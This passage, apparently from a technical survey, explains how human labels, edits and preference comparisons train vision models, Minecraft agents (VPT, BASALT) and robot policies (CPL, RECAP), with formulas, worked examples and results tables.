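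LLaVA-RLHF collected overall rankings of answers, as is usual for language models, but ranking long descriptions doesn't show which phrase was wrong. *RLHF-V* (2023) instead had people edit the faulty passages. If a man's blue hat is described as red, the annotator changes only that word. The original and edited versions then form a preference pair that differs only where a mistake was corrected.

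To test the value of the edits, *RLHF-V* replaced them with 2,200 of LLaVA-RLHF's human preferences about hallucination, and found that the model learned more efficiently from the edits. Ordinary DPO did worse than a version adapted to use the detailed edits. The edits also reduced over-generalisation, where a model describes what that kind of scene would normally contain. However, *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that marking individual passages takes more annotation work than judging a whole response, which makes it harder to cover large and varied collections of images.

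Conventional labels can also help to reduce hallucination, as *RLHF-V* found with older human-annotated datasets. *GenSeg-R1* addresses a related fault in segmentation, where a model marks an object that the user asked for but the picture doesn't contain. It rewards the model for reporting no target and penalises it for inventing a box, which requires only a label marking the object as absent. Such a label can't show whether a longer description is clear or leaves out something important.

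### Learning which things people find similar

The labels used to train an image classifier usually give an object's category but little information about how categories relate. For example, they don't indicate that a wolf is more like a dog than a lorry is. Many uses of vision models depend on these relations, because searching for similar pictures or recognising a new category from a few examples means comparing the vectors the model produces for images.

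*Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) compared these vectors with people's judgments in an odd-one-out task. People see three pictures and choose the one least like the other two, which implies that the remaining pair are the most similar. To get the model's choice, a program calculates the similarity of each pair of vectors and picks the picture left out of the most similar pair.

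The judgments come from THINGS, which *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) describes as 4.7 million responses from 12,340 people about 1,854 pictures of objects. These pictures can form about 1.06 billion triplets, so people have judged less than 0.5% of them, and a model trained on the judgments has to infer the rest.

The Bradley-Terry formula extends naturally from two options to three. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of pictures $i$ and $j$, the probability that a person chooses $k$ as the odd one out is

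$$P(k \text{ is odd}) = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{ij}} + e^{s_{ik}} + e^{s_{jk}}}$$

If the dog and wolf have a similarity of 3, and each has a similarity of 1 to the lorry, the formula predicts that 79% of people will choose the lorry. Training adjusts the similarities until such predictions fit people's choices.

"Human alignment of neural network representations" found that larger models trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, classified pictures more accurately but did not consistently agree better with people about similarity. A linear transformation of the models' vectors, learned from people's odd-one-out choices, substantially improved agreement. Agreement also improved on pictures left out of training and on two other datasets, in which people had arranged pictures by similarity.

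Fitting a linear transformation too closely to the THINGS judgments could also blur fine differences between objects, such as those between breeds of dog, because the judgments mostly concern broad differences. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) guards against this by preserving the similarities between neighbouring pictures while adjusting the broader structure. It applies the transformation to a teacher model and uses the result to train other vision models, which improved at learning from a few examples and at detecting inputs unlike their training data. Tasks that depend on position or number should in principle benefit less, because a judgment about three separate objects contains no information about either.

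### When a label is enough

For boxes, masks, counts and categories, labels usually provide feedback with less human work than pairwise comparisons do. Once an annotator has labelled an image, a program can score any number of attempts at it. Rex-Omni's second stage used eight attempts per image, so one pass through its 66,000 examples produced 528,000 scores with no new human work. Comparing every pair of attempts would take 28 human judgments per image. A label also contains more information than a comparison, since it shows where the box should be.

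Comparisons are more useful for colourisation and for the overall quality of a description, where many answers are acceptable and people can recognise a better one without being able to specify it. Similarity is also hard to label directly, because people find it much easier to pick the odd one out than to rate how alike a dog and a wolf are. The evidence from *RLHF-V* favours edits over comparisons for false statements in an otherwise good description.

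Even when labels are available, someone has to decide which mistakes matter most. The researchers chose a penalty of 0.3 for a duplicate box, but a user searching an archive might accept many false boxes to avoid missing one object. Susano Pinto and colleagues suggest choosing the reward according to how the output will be used. If a robot uses a detector to pick things up, for example, developers could train the detector to make successful grasps more likely.

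## Minecraft agents and feedback on whole episodes

One of the four tasks in BASALT, a competition that Milani and colleagues held in 2022, was to build a house in the video game Minecraft that suits the village around it. A program can't check this against a label, as it can with an object detector's boxes. The agent sees the screen and controls the keyboard and mouse 20 times a second for up to 12 minutes, or 14,400 steps. A person who picks the better of two full-length attempts gives a single judgment about 28,800 actions.

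The judgment shows which attempt was better but not which actions made it better. WebGPT had the same credit assignment problem, but it took at most 100 browsing actions before writing its answer.

### How one judgment spreads over an episode

In their Atari work, Christiano and colleagues applied the Bradley-Terry formula to the sum of the rewards in each clip. Because only the sum matters, a judgment pushes on the reward at every step in a clip with the same strength, $1 - P$, where $P$ is the probability that the reward model gave to the person's choice. If the reward model is undecided between two 14,400-step attempts, with $P = 0.5$, training pushes up the reward at every step of the preferred attempt with a strength of 0.5 and pushes down the reward at every step of the rejected one equally hard.

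If the preferred agent spent three minutes digging a pointless hole and then built a decent house, the digging gets as much credit as the building. To learn that digging deserves less credit, the reward model needs further comparisons, in which agents that dig holes tend to lose. Actions equally common in both attempts, such as walking, mostly cancel out.

Shorter clips spread the credit over fewer actions. Two seconds of Minecraft contain 40 steps, so a comparison of two such clips covers 80 actions instead of 28,800. But a person judging such a short clip has to consider what the agent is likely to achieve later, which the sum of the rewards within the clip doesn't include.

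### Do people judge rewards or decisions?

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues proposed that people judge how good the agent's decisions were. Their example compares two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is heading straight for the wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the second, it escapes with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum of rewards, because only the scrape lowers the reward, but most people would probably prefer the second.

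Their model uses regret, which measures how much worse the agent did than it could have done. For a clip in which every action has a predictable result,

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the total reward that the best possible policy would collect from situation $s$ onwards. The chance that a person prefers A is then $\sigma(\text{regret}_B - \text{regret}_A)$.

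Suppose the agent loses one point per step and starts five steps from its goal, so $V^*(s_{\text{start}}) = -5$. In clip A it takes two steps towards the goal, and in clip B it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the summed-reward formula predicts an even split. Clip A ends three steps from the goal, so its regret is $-5 - (-2 - 3) = 0$. Clip B ends seven steps away, so its regret is $-5 - (-2 - 7) = 4$. The regret model therefore predicts that 98% of people will prefer A.

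When outcomes depend partly on chance, the general version of the formula compares each action's expected result with that of the best available action. Buying a lottery ticket therefore counts as a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

Knox and colleagues tested both models on people's judgments of clips of a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move had a small cost that depended on the road. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the team had 1,812 judgments from 50 people. The average loss in predicting these judgments was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for summed rewards and 0.57 for regret. These losses roughly correspond to giving people's actual choices probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57%, so regret predicted the choices modestly better than summed rewards did.

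The difference mattered more when the team trained policies on rewards learned from small sets of judgments. The regret model then produced near-optimal policies more often than the summed-reward model. With larger sets, both models did well, but the summed-reward model did so only with a second batch of comparisons that the team had collected to improve it. Without that batch, its policies did worse than acting at random.

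The regret model assumes that people can recognise a good decision. The experiment suited that assumption because participants first learned the rules, practised driving the van and saw the rewards as sums of money. Someone who has never built a house in Minecraft may not be able to recognise a good decision there. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how the interface presents the question.

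Summed rewards have another weakness when an episode can end early. Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change comparisons between clips of equal length, but it can change the best policy. In the grid example, adding two points turns a penalty of one point per step into a gain of one point, and the agent does best by never reaching the goal. In BASALT, the agent ends the episode by pressing the escape key, so a reward model trained on equal-length clips could easily teach it never to do so. Regret avoids this problem because changing which decisions are best also changes the predicted preferences.

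The regret and summed-reward models can make identical predictions for complete episodes. If both episodes begin in the same situation and every action has a predictable result, the starting values cancel and no reward remains to be earned at the end, so only the summed rewards differ. Regret better describes how people judge clips, but it therefore adds little when they compare whole attempts at building a house in the same world.

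This may be one reason summed rewards remain common. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that they make a reward function simpler to learn, and that the main method for fine-tuning language models can be derived from either preference model.

### Learning a policy from regret

To calculate regret, one needs to know how the best possible policy would do, but finding that policy is the purpose of training. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, found a way around this. They used a form of reinforcement learning that also rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied. In that setting, the regret of an action is simply $-\alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$, where $\pi^*$ is the best policy and $\alpha$ sets the value of variety. Substituting the policy under training, $\pi_\theta$, gives

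$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\alpha \sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi_\theta(a_t^A \mid s_t^A) - \alpha \sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi_\theta(a_t^B \mid s_t^B)\Big)$$

where $\gamma$ gives later steps less weight. Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) trains the policy directly on this formula, with no reward model and no reinforcement learning. Suppose $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are both 1. If the policy gives the two actions in clip A probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and those in clip B 0.5 and 0.1, the products are 0.2 and 0.05. The formula predicts that 80% of people will prefer A. If a person does choose A, training makes its actions more likely relative to B's.

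Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is a special case of this approach in which each clip is one step long and both clips start from the same situation. For a language model, the step is the whole response and the situation is the prompt.

Most of the evidence for CPL comes from six simulated robot-arm tasks. A policy that had already mastered the tasks provided synthetic labels for comparing segments of 64 steps. With readings of the robot's position, CPL beat earlier methods on five of the six tasks, even with only one comparison for every two segments. With camera images and equally few comparisons, it roughly matched a method that learned a reward first, but trained in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5. Because the labels followed the regret model, these experiments show that the optimisation works but don't show that people judge by regret.

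The researchers also used real human preferences to train two simulated walking robots. The table compares CPL with two methods that learn a reward and then apply reinforcement learning. Higher scores are better.

| Robot and data | Human preferences | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium-expert | 100 | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 500 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
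| Hopper, medium-expert | 100 | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 500 | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

CPL clearly outperformed both alternatives on one dataset and did much worse than both on another. Hejna and colleagues suggest that it did poorly because a single person labelled that dataset using rules planned in advance, which may not match the regret model. That explanation is plausible, but there is still little evidence from human feedback in CPL's favour.

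CPL also doesn't solve the credit problem for long episodes. Apart from the discount $\gamma$, it still gives every action in the preferred segment the same weight, and it needs a lot of GPU memory for long segments. Its 64-step segments would last 3.2 seconds in Minecraft, and a full-length attempt at a house is 225 times as long.

### VPT: learning to play from video

An agent acting at random would almost never build anything for people to compare. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, gave Minecraft agents a better starting point by training a foundation model on videos of people playing. Online videos show what happened on the screen but not which keys the player pressed, so behavioural cloning can't use them directly. The OpenAI team added the missing actions in three steps:

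1. Contractors played Minecraft while software recorded their screens, key presses and mouse movements.
2. The team trained an inverse dynamics model on 1,962 hours of these recordings to work out the action at each moment from the frames before and after it. On new recordings, it identified 90.6% of key presses correctly.
3. This model labelled about 70,000 hours of online video, and the team trained the VPT model to copy the labelled actions.

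The inverse dynamics model has an easier task than the agent because it can see what happens next. If a block breaks in the following frames, the player was probably attacking it. The agent has to choose an action from past frames alone, which requires some idea of what a player would be trying to do. Baker and colleagues found that about 100 hours of recordings, costing around $2,000, would have been almost as useful for labeling the videos as the larger set they used.

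The largest VPT model had 500 million parameters and took about nine days to train on 720 graphics processors. It could chop down trees, swim, hunt and climb by placing blocks under its feet. But it made only 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. A crafting table is an early step towards most tools, and a skilled player needs about 50 seconds to make one. Training the model further to imitate recordings of people building simple houses raised its crafting-table rate 213-fold.

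The team then used reinforcement learning to fine-tune a smaller VPT model, with 248 million parameters, to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, a task that usually takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes. They wrote the reward by hand, giving the agent points for each item on the way, such as logs, a wooden pickaxe and iron ore. Training took about 1.3 million episodes, or roughly 25 years of play.

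An agent with no pretraining earned almost no reward. One that started from the general VPT model learned to make furnaces but never smelted iron. The best agent had an extra round of cloning on videos of people starting a new game. It made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. The rates for human players with the same goal were 57%, 15% and 12%. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the extra videos helped the agent avoid a faulty way of crafting, because people consistently make crafting tables and simple tools in the first minutes of a game.

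Baker and colleagues also used a KL penalty, but for a different reason from the InstructGPT team. They needed to keep the agent from forgetting skills before those skills could earn any reward. The general model was trained on video of people smelting iron, but an agent still learning to collect wood had no chance to practise smelting. Without the penalty, the agent lost such skills and never got beyond logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables.

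The hand-written reward made credit assignment much easier than human judgments would. A skilled player can make wooden tools in 1.2 minutes, so the reward comes soon after the actions that earned it. Nobody can write a similar list of rewarded items for building a house that suits its village.

### BASALT 2021: few teams used human judgments

The BASALT organisers wanted methods for tasks like this. They described four tasks in plain English and gave the teams no reward function:

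- Find a cave within three minutes, without digging down to one.
- Build a beautiful waterfall and take a scenic picture of it within five minutes.
- Build a pen beside a village house and put at least two animals of the same kind in it within five minutes.
- Build a house in the style of the village and give a brief tour within 12 minutes, without damaging the village.

*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that none of the top teams in the first competition used people's judgments during training. The winning team, KAIROS, combined scripts, a navigation policy cloned from demonstrations and a classifier trained on about 82,000 labelled images. The second-placed team trained its agent only on demonstrations and gave it a memory, which helped it stay near a finished waterfall and end the episode instead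 of walking away.

The third-placed team, NotYourRL, did train a reward model on comparisons, but ran out of time to collect them from people. A program labelled the clips instead. It always ranked human play above the agent's play, the agent's play above random actions, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model predicted these labels with over 80% accuracy on every task, but training on it didn't visibly improve the agent, so the team left that stage out of its entry. The labels contained little information about the task. A reward model could predict them well by recognising human play or the end of an episode, without learning what makes a good waterfall. The team thought real human feedback would probably have worked better.

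### BASALT 2022: scripts and detectors won

In 2022 the organisers kept the four tasks but focused the competition on fine-tuning. They gave teams the VPT models, over 600 hours of human demonstrations and a baseline agent, which was a VPT model trained to imitate those demonstrations. They also retrained the finalists' agents to check the results. Each team's code could run for up to four days in total for all four tasks on one Nvidia K80 graphics processor, and could use at most ten hours of human feedback.

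People then compared videos of the agents attempting the tasks. After removing 417 poor answers, the organisers had 3,049 valid comparisons from 65 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They used TrueSkill, a rating system for competitive games, to turn the comparisons into scores, then rescaled these for each task so that an average agent would be near zero. The table includes two skilled human players and an agent that acted at random.

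| Player or team | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Human 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (first) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| voggite (third) | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
| Cloning baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
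| KAIROS | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.31 | −0.38 |
| Random | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

GoUp won by dividing each task into parts. A VPT model, fine-tuned on the cave demonstrations, moved the agent around. Other networks detected caves, animals, mountain tops and flat ground, and scripts took over once the agent had found a suitable place. For the house, the scripts built the pillars, walls and doors in a fixed order. The team labelled about 26,000 images to train its detectors and classifiers, so it used plenty of human input, but no judgments of the agent's behaviour.

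UniTeam's agent used VPT to search the demonstrations for the moment most like its current situation, then copied what the person had done next. It searched again after 128 steps, or earlier if the two situations had become too different. The third-placed team, voggite, improved the cloning baseline by giving more weight to rare but important actions. For example, the agent pours out the water bucket only a few times in an episode, but this marks when it should climb down and take a picture.

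Two teams followed the competition's theme more closely by learning from preferences. KABasalt planned to clone the demonstrations, train a reward model on people's comparisons and then use reinforcement learning. KAIROS asked people to compare videos of the agent during training and added a reward output to the VPT network to learn from their choices. Its policy learned from this reward and the demonstrations at the same time. Both teams won research prizes for their ideas, but their agents finished slightly below the cloning baseline.

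### Was the method or the budget at fault?

The limits alone could explain much of this result. Watching 25 pairs of full-length house attempts at normal speed would take all ten hours available for the four tasks. Many attempts were shorter, and workers in the final evaluation averaged about 5.4 minutes per comparison, including several additional questions. At that rate, ten hours would allow about 110 comparisons across the four tasks. Christiano and colleagues used 700 comparisons for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game, with clips a second or two long.

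The agents also had little time to train in the game. At normal game speed, four days allow about 230 full-length attempts at each task. VPT's reinforcement learning had used 1.3 million episodes, with rewards for intermediate progress. Faster or parallel simulation could have allowed more attempts, but hardly that many on one K80.

Engineering also took time, as KABasalt's main contribution was connecting VPT to existing software for imitation and reinforcement learning, which had incompatible interfaces. Its low score may therefore be due more to an unfinished system than to any weakness in learning from preferences.

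However, UniTeam and voggite beat the baseline under the same rules by making better use of the demonstrations, as did most of the other teams on the leaderboard. KAIROS itself had won in 2021 with scripts and a classifier, finishing well ahead of the baseline. Scores from different years aren't directly comparable, but its fall from far above the baseline to just below it suggests that preference learning was a poor choice under these limits. The rules also favoured scripts in one respect, because the ten-hour limit covered feedback during retraining but not the time GoUp's members had spent writing code beforehand.

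A larger budget would not solve the credit problem, and VPT's short memory may make it worse. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) notes that VPT's input covers only the last 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds. A reward model with the same window could receive frames of the agent placing a block but might have none showing whether the other walls were standing.

To separate the effect of the method from the effect of limited feedback and practice, a team would have to train the same agent with and without human preferences, using different amounts of feedback. Milani and colleagues report no such comparison. The competition shows that preference learning didn't help with about a hundred judgments and a few hundred attempts, but it gives little evidence about what would happen with thousands of judgments and much more practice.

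### Fewer draws and more detailed questions

In 2021, raters called 80% of their comparisons between agents a draw. In 2022, the figure was 28% for caves, 31% for waterfalls and 44% for both animal pens and houses. The share of draws matters for training because a draw only trains the reward model to give both attempts the same score. If 80% of 110 comparisons are draws, only 22 show which attempt was better.

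Better agents may explain part of the fall in draws. VPT gave every team an agent that could already explore, so raters could compare what the agents did in the places they reached. But the organisers had also replaced a small group of contractors with Mechanical Turk workers, and Milani and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain the difference. The new workers had to pass a test of Minecraft knowledge and give a written reason for each choice. Writing a reason may have made them look harder for a difference, or more willing to pick a winner when there was none. Nobody showed the same videos to both groups, so the fall in draws is weak evidence that the agents improved.

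In 2023 the organisers released the competition's data as a public benchmark, which Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues describe in *BEDD*. The benchmark contains 13,928 videos of people doing the tasks, 361 hours in total, and the 3,049 comparisons. The workers spent 273 hours on the comparisons and gave 27,905 answers, about nine for each pair. They judged which agent did better overall, which seemed more human and which did better on parts of the task, such as choosing a location.

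These answers help with credit assignment because they narrow down what went wrong. For example, GoUp's agent created waterfalls almost as often as the human players, but it did much worse at choosing a good place and taking the picture. In the cave task, it was reasonably good at reaching places likely to have caves, but it often failed to find one. *BEDD* suggests that the agent's cave detector was the weak point. An overall preference would have hidden both problems. No trained agent did better than the human players on any of the measures.

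### Preferences in other games

*Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (Jelley, Cao and colleagues, 2024) applied the full language-model procedure to a much shorter task. In the console game Bleeding Edge, players start on an island and leave it by one of three jump pads. The researchers wanted the agent to always use the same one. Reaching it takes about ten seconds, or 100 steps at ten actions a second.

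They first trained a model with 103 million parameters to copy 9,875 hours of human play. It reached one of the jump pads in 56% of attempts, while an agent acting at random never did. Training it further to copy 300 successful examples raised this to 89%. The attempts were spread fairly evenly over the three pads, because the agent had not yet been trained to prefer the right one.

Jelley and colleagues next trained a reward model on comparisons between the agent's own attempts. A program judged each comparison, choosing the attempt that reached the right pad or, if the results were similar, the faster one. The reward model worked better when it reused the agent's network, as InstructGPT's reward model had reused a language model. With about 100 comparisons, it predicted more than 90% of the program's choices on new attempts. The researchers estimate that a person could make that many comparisons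 in less than an hour.

Reinforcement learning then gave each attempt a single reward at the end and made all of the attempt's actions more or less likely together. After 9,600 attempts, or about a day of play, the agent consistently reached the chosen pad. An agent can therefore learn from one score per episode when the episode is short and the agent already succeeds some of the time. A full-length house attempt has 144 times as many steps, and its quality depends on much more than where the agent ends up. The program also never made careless or inconsistent choices, so human raters would probably need to make more comparisons.

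Another way to reduce the credit problem is to collect feedback while the agent plays, so that each rating comes soon after the behaviour it concerns. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) did this with 50 people and three small games: bowling, a treasure hunt and one-on-one hide-and-seek. People guided the agent for five minutes in bowling and ten in the other games. The agent then continued training without them, using a reward model learned from their feedback. Earlier work trained this model to reproduce people's numerical ratings, whereas *Pref-GUIDE* uses preference-based learning. Because the quality of live feedback varies from person to person, it also tests the method separately on feedback from the 15 people who did best on cognitive tests.

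Work on Minecraft has also tried using feedback to tune fewer parameters. *Preference Goal Tuning* (2024) freezes the agent's policy and adjusts only its latent goal, a vector that specifies what the policy should do. This suits an agent that already has the necessary skills but doesn't use them for the task. It can't teach the agent new skills.

Preference learning is not the usual way to train Minecraft agents. *Optimus-2* (2025) describes earlier agents as trained mainly by reinforcement learning or behavioural cloning, and notes that many newer ones also take a goal, usually a written instruction. An instruction such as "build a house" specifies the task but not what would make one house better than another.

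## Robot policies trained with human labels and corrections

Unlike Minecraft agents, which practise in a game, robots have to practise on real objects. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy made by training a vision-language model (VLM) to output motor commands. VLAs give robotics a general pretrained starting point, which it lacked when OpenAI trained InstructGPT.

One example is $\pi_{0.6}$, from the company Physical Intelligence. It receives camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and grippers, and an instruction such as "make me an espresso". It writes the next subtask as text, such as "pick up the coffee cup". An 860-million-parameter network attached to a 4-billion-parameter VLM then turns random noise into a short sequence of movements, the way an image-generating flow model turns noise into a picture. The robot receives 50 commands a second.

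### Why robots strain the method

Practice on a physical robot is slow, and mistakes can do damage. If a robot spills coffee or crushes a box, someone has to clean up and reset the scene before the next attempt. This also makes comparisons harder to collect than with a language model, which can answer the same prompt twice. A robot that has just crushed a box can't try another movement from the same position.

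Many vision-language-action models (VLAs) generate movements with a flow model, so, like most image generators, they don't provide exact probabilities for their outputs. Image researchers generated large batches of new samples for every update, but this is too slow on real robots.

### RECAP: from success labels to a value function

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *$\pi_{0.6}^*$*, describe a training method that avoids most of these difficulties. They call it RECAP, short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies", and the star in the model's name marks the version trained this way. For each task, the team fine-tunes the model on demonstrations and then repeats three steps:

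1. The robot attempts the task a few hundred times. People label each episode as a success or a failure, and in some episodes an expert takes over by remote control to make a correction.
2. The team trains a value function, which predicts how well an episode will go from a given moment onwards, on all the data collected for the task so far.
3. The value function helps to mark each recorded action as good or bad, and the policy trains on all the actions together with their marks.

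The success label determines the reward at each step $t$:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the last step of a success} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the last step of a failure} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

where $C_{\text{fail}}$ is a large constant. The total reward from any moment in a successful episode is therefore minus the number of steps still needed. A faster success scores higher than a slower one, and a failure scores lower than either. Suppose that an episode has four ordinary steps and a last one. If it succeeds, the totals from each moment onwards are −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0. If it fails and $C_{\text{fail}}$ is 20, they are −24, −23, −22, −21 and −20.

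The value function learns to predict these totals from the camera images and the instruction. It has the same design as the policy but uses a smaller VLM, with 670 million parameters. Because tasks take different amounts of time, the team rescales the totals for each task to lie between −1 and 0.

The value function assigns a probability to each of 201 bins. If the bins are evenly spaced and the longest episode of a task lasts 200 seconds, neighbouring bins are one second apart. A robot might finish folding a half-folded shirt quickly or struggle with it for a long time, and the bins can represent both possibilities. To get a single value, the method averages the bins' values, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a prediction of 70% for −0.2 and 30% for −0.4 gives −0.26.

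### From values to "Advantage: positive"

The advantage of an action is the difference between how things went after it and how the value function expected them to go:

$$A_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Here $V(o_t)$ is the predicted value of what the robot observes at step $t$, and $N$ is the number of steps the calculation looks ahead. The team uses 50 steps, or about one second, when fine-tuning on a task. The example below uses $N = 1$ and leaves the values unscaled. In it, a robot folds a shirt in four actions, dropping a sleeve on the way.

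| Action | Value before | Value after | Advantage | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasps the shirt | −6 | −4 | −1 − 4 + 6 = 1 | negative |
| Drops a sleeve | −4 | −7 | −1 − 7 + 4 = −4 | negative |
| Recovers the sleeve and folds | −7 | −3 | −1 − 3 + 7 = 3 | positive |
| Stacks the shirt | −3 | 0 | −1 + 0 + 3 = 2 | positive |

An action gets a positive mark if its advantage is above a threshold, here 1.5. Two of the four actions get a negative mark even though the episode succeeded, and a failed episode can likewise contain actions with positive marks. Marking each action eases the credit problem that a single label for a whole episode creates, as long as the value function has been trained on enough other episodes to estimate how much time a dropped sleeve usually adds.

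Amin and colleagues chose the threshold separately for each task. During fine-tuning, they usually set it so that about 40% of the robot's actions counted as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, they lowered the share to about 10% because the policy already succeeded most of the time but was slow, and a stricter threshold favours its fastest movements.

Corrections are an exception in that every action by the expert counts as positive, whatever the value function predicts. This assumes that experts make good corrections. Amin and colleagues don't expect corrections to be enough on their own, because taking over interrupts the task, and a person can rescue a falling cup but can't easily make every movement slightly faster. The T-shirt task used no corrections, since useful ones became hard to give as the policy approached the expert's speed.

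The mark reaches the policy as ordinary text. During training, the input includes the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", and the policy learns to reproduce the action that followed. The loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, \ell) \;-\; \alpha \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid I_t, o_t, \ell)\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the instruction, $I_t$ is the mark and $\alpha$ sets the balance between training without the mark and training with it. In practice, the team leaves out the mark 30% of the time instead of tuning $\alpha$. For the movements that come from the flow model, the usual flow-training error takes the place of the logarithm, so the method never needs an exact probability.

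During operation, the policy's input always includes "Advantage: positive". Failed episodes stay in the training data because the policy learns from them which actions go with "Advantage: negative".

This simple procedure is related to the KL-penalised objective for language models, but RECAP multiplies each reference probability by a different factor:

$$\hat\pi(a \mid o, \ell) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o, \ell) \left( \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid I, o, \ell)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o, \ell)} \right)^{\beta}$$

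$I$ stands for a positive mark, and the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the mixture of people and earlier policies that produced the data. The fraction measures how much more common an action is among actions marked positive than among all actions in the data.

Suppose 80% of recorded grasps are careful and 20% are quick, and that all the quick grasps and a quarter of the careful ones are marked positive. Quick grasps then make up half of the positive ones. With $\beta = 1$, asking for a positive action raises the share of quick grasps from 20% to 50%. With $\beta = 2$, the share rises to 80%. Setting $\beta$ above 1 requires classifier-free guidance, the technique that strengthens a prompt's effect in image generators. Amin and colleagues mostly keep $\beta$ at 1 because high values can make the robot's movements too aggressive.

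In theory, the new policy is at least as good as the one that produced the data. This guarantee assumes that the advantages are correct, but in practice a value function only estimates them.

### Laundry, espresso and boxes

Amin and colleagues tested the method on a robot with two arms and three cameras. The baseline in the table is the same model after fine-tuning on demonstrations but before it learned from its own attempts. Throughput is the number of successful attempts per hour, so a policy that makes 20 attempts an hour and succeeds in 90% of them has a throughput of 18.

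| Task and time limit | Robot experience | Throughput | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts (200 seconds) | Two rounds of 300 attempts, no corrections | Up by 50% | Over 90% |
| Fold varied laundry (500 seconds) | 450 attempts, plus 287 with corrections | More than doubled | Below 90%; failures about halved |
| Make a double espresso (200 seconds) | 414 attempts, plus 429 with corrections | More than doubled | Over 90%; failures about halved |
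| Fold, label and stack a box (600 seconds) | Two rounds of 600 attempts, plus 360 with corrections | Doubled | About 90% for folding and labelling |

For varied laundry, the policy trained on 11 kinds of clothing, but the team tested it only on button-up shirts, which are among the hardest. Box throughput fell after the first round and doubled only after the second. Most box failures were timeouts.

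These tasks needed far fewer attempts than InstructGPT's 256,000. Even if every espresso attempt had lasted the full 200 seconds, all 843 would have taken about 47 hours of robot time. Fewer attempts were enough partly because the model's pretraining included tens of thousands of hours of robot demonstrations, and partly because training reused each attempt many times.

The T-shirt result gives the clearest evidence that the robot can learn from success labels alone. For espresso, varied laundry and boxes, the policy learned from success labels and corrections together, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

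Another test targeted one mistake. The robot had to fold an orange T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position that often led the baseline to fold it wrongly. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time. The paper's main text attributes this to reinforcement learning without corrections, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment. The result therefore shows that RECAP can remove a specific fault, but it isn't reliable evidence that success labels alone were enough.

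The robot also made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. These runs suggest the policy is robust, but they are demonstrations without a comparison.

### Comparison with PPO and weighted imitation

Amin and colleagues compared RECAP with two other ways of using the same value function, training all three on the same T-shirt data. One of them, advantage-weighted regression (AWR), is behavioural cloning that gives more weight to actions with a higher advantage. It reached a reasonable success rate, but the robot worked more slowly than with RECAP. The policy learns almost nothing from low-advantage actions in AWR, whereas RECAP trains on them at full weight under the "negative" label.

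The other method was a version of PPO that estimates the probability of a movement from a single denoising step. The team had to limit its updates tightly to keep training stable, and the method then improved little on the baseline. RECAP had by far the highest throughput of the three methods.

The comparison slightly favored AWR and PPO, because they learned from data that robots had collected while running RECAP. But PPO works best when the current policy keeps producing new attempts, and here it had to learn from a fixed dataset. The experiment is good evidence for RECAP when new attempts are hard to collect, but it doesn't show that RECAP would beat PPO in a fast simulator.

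RECAP still needs people to label episodes, make corrections and reset the scene. It also explores little, since new behaviour comes only from random variation in the policy and corrections. If neither produces a better way to fold a sleeve, the value function has nothing better to mark as positive.

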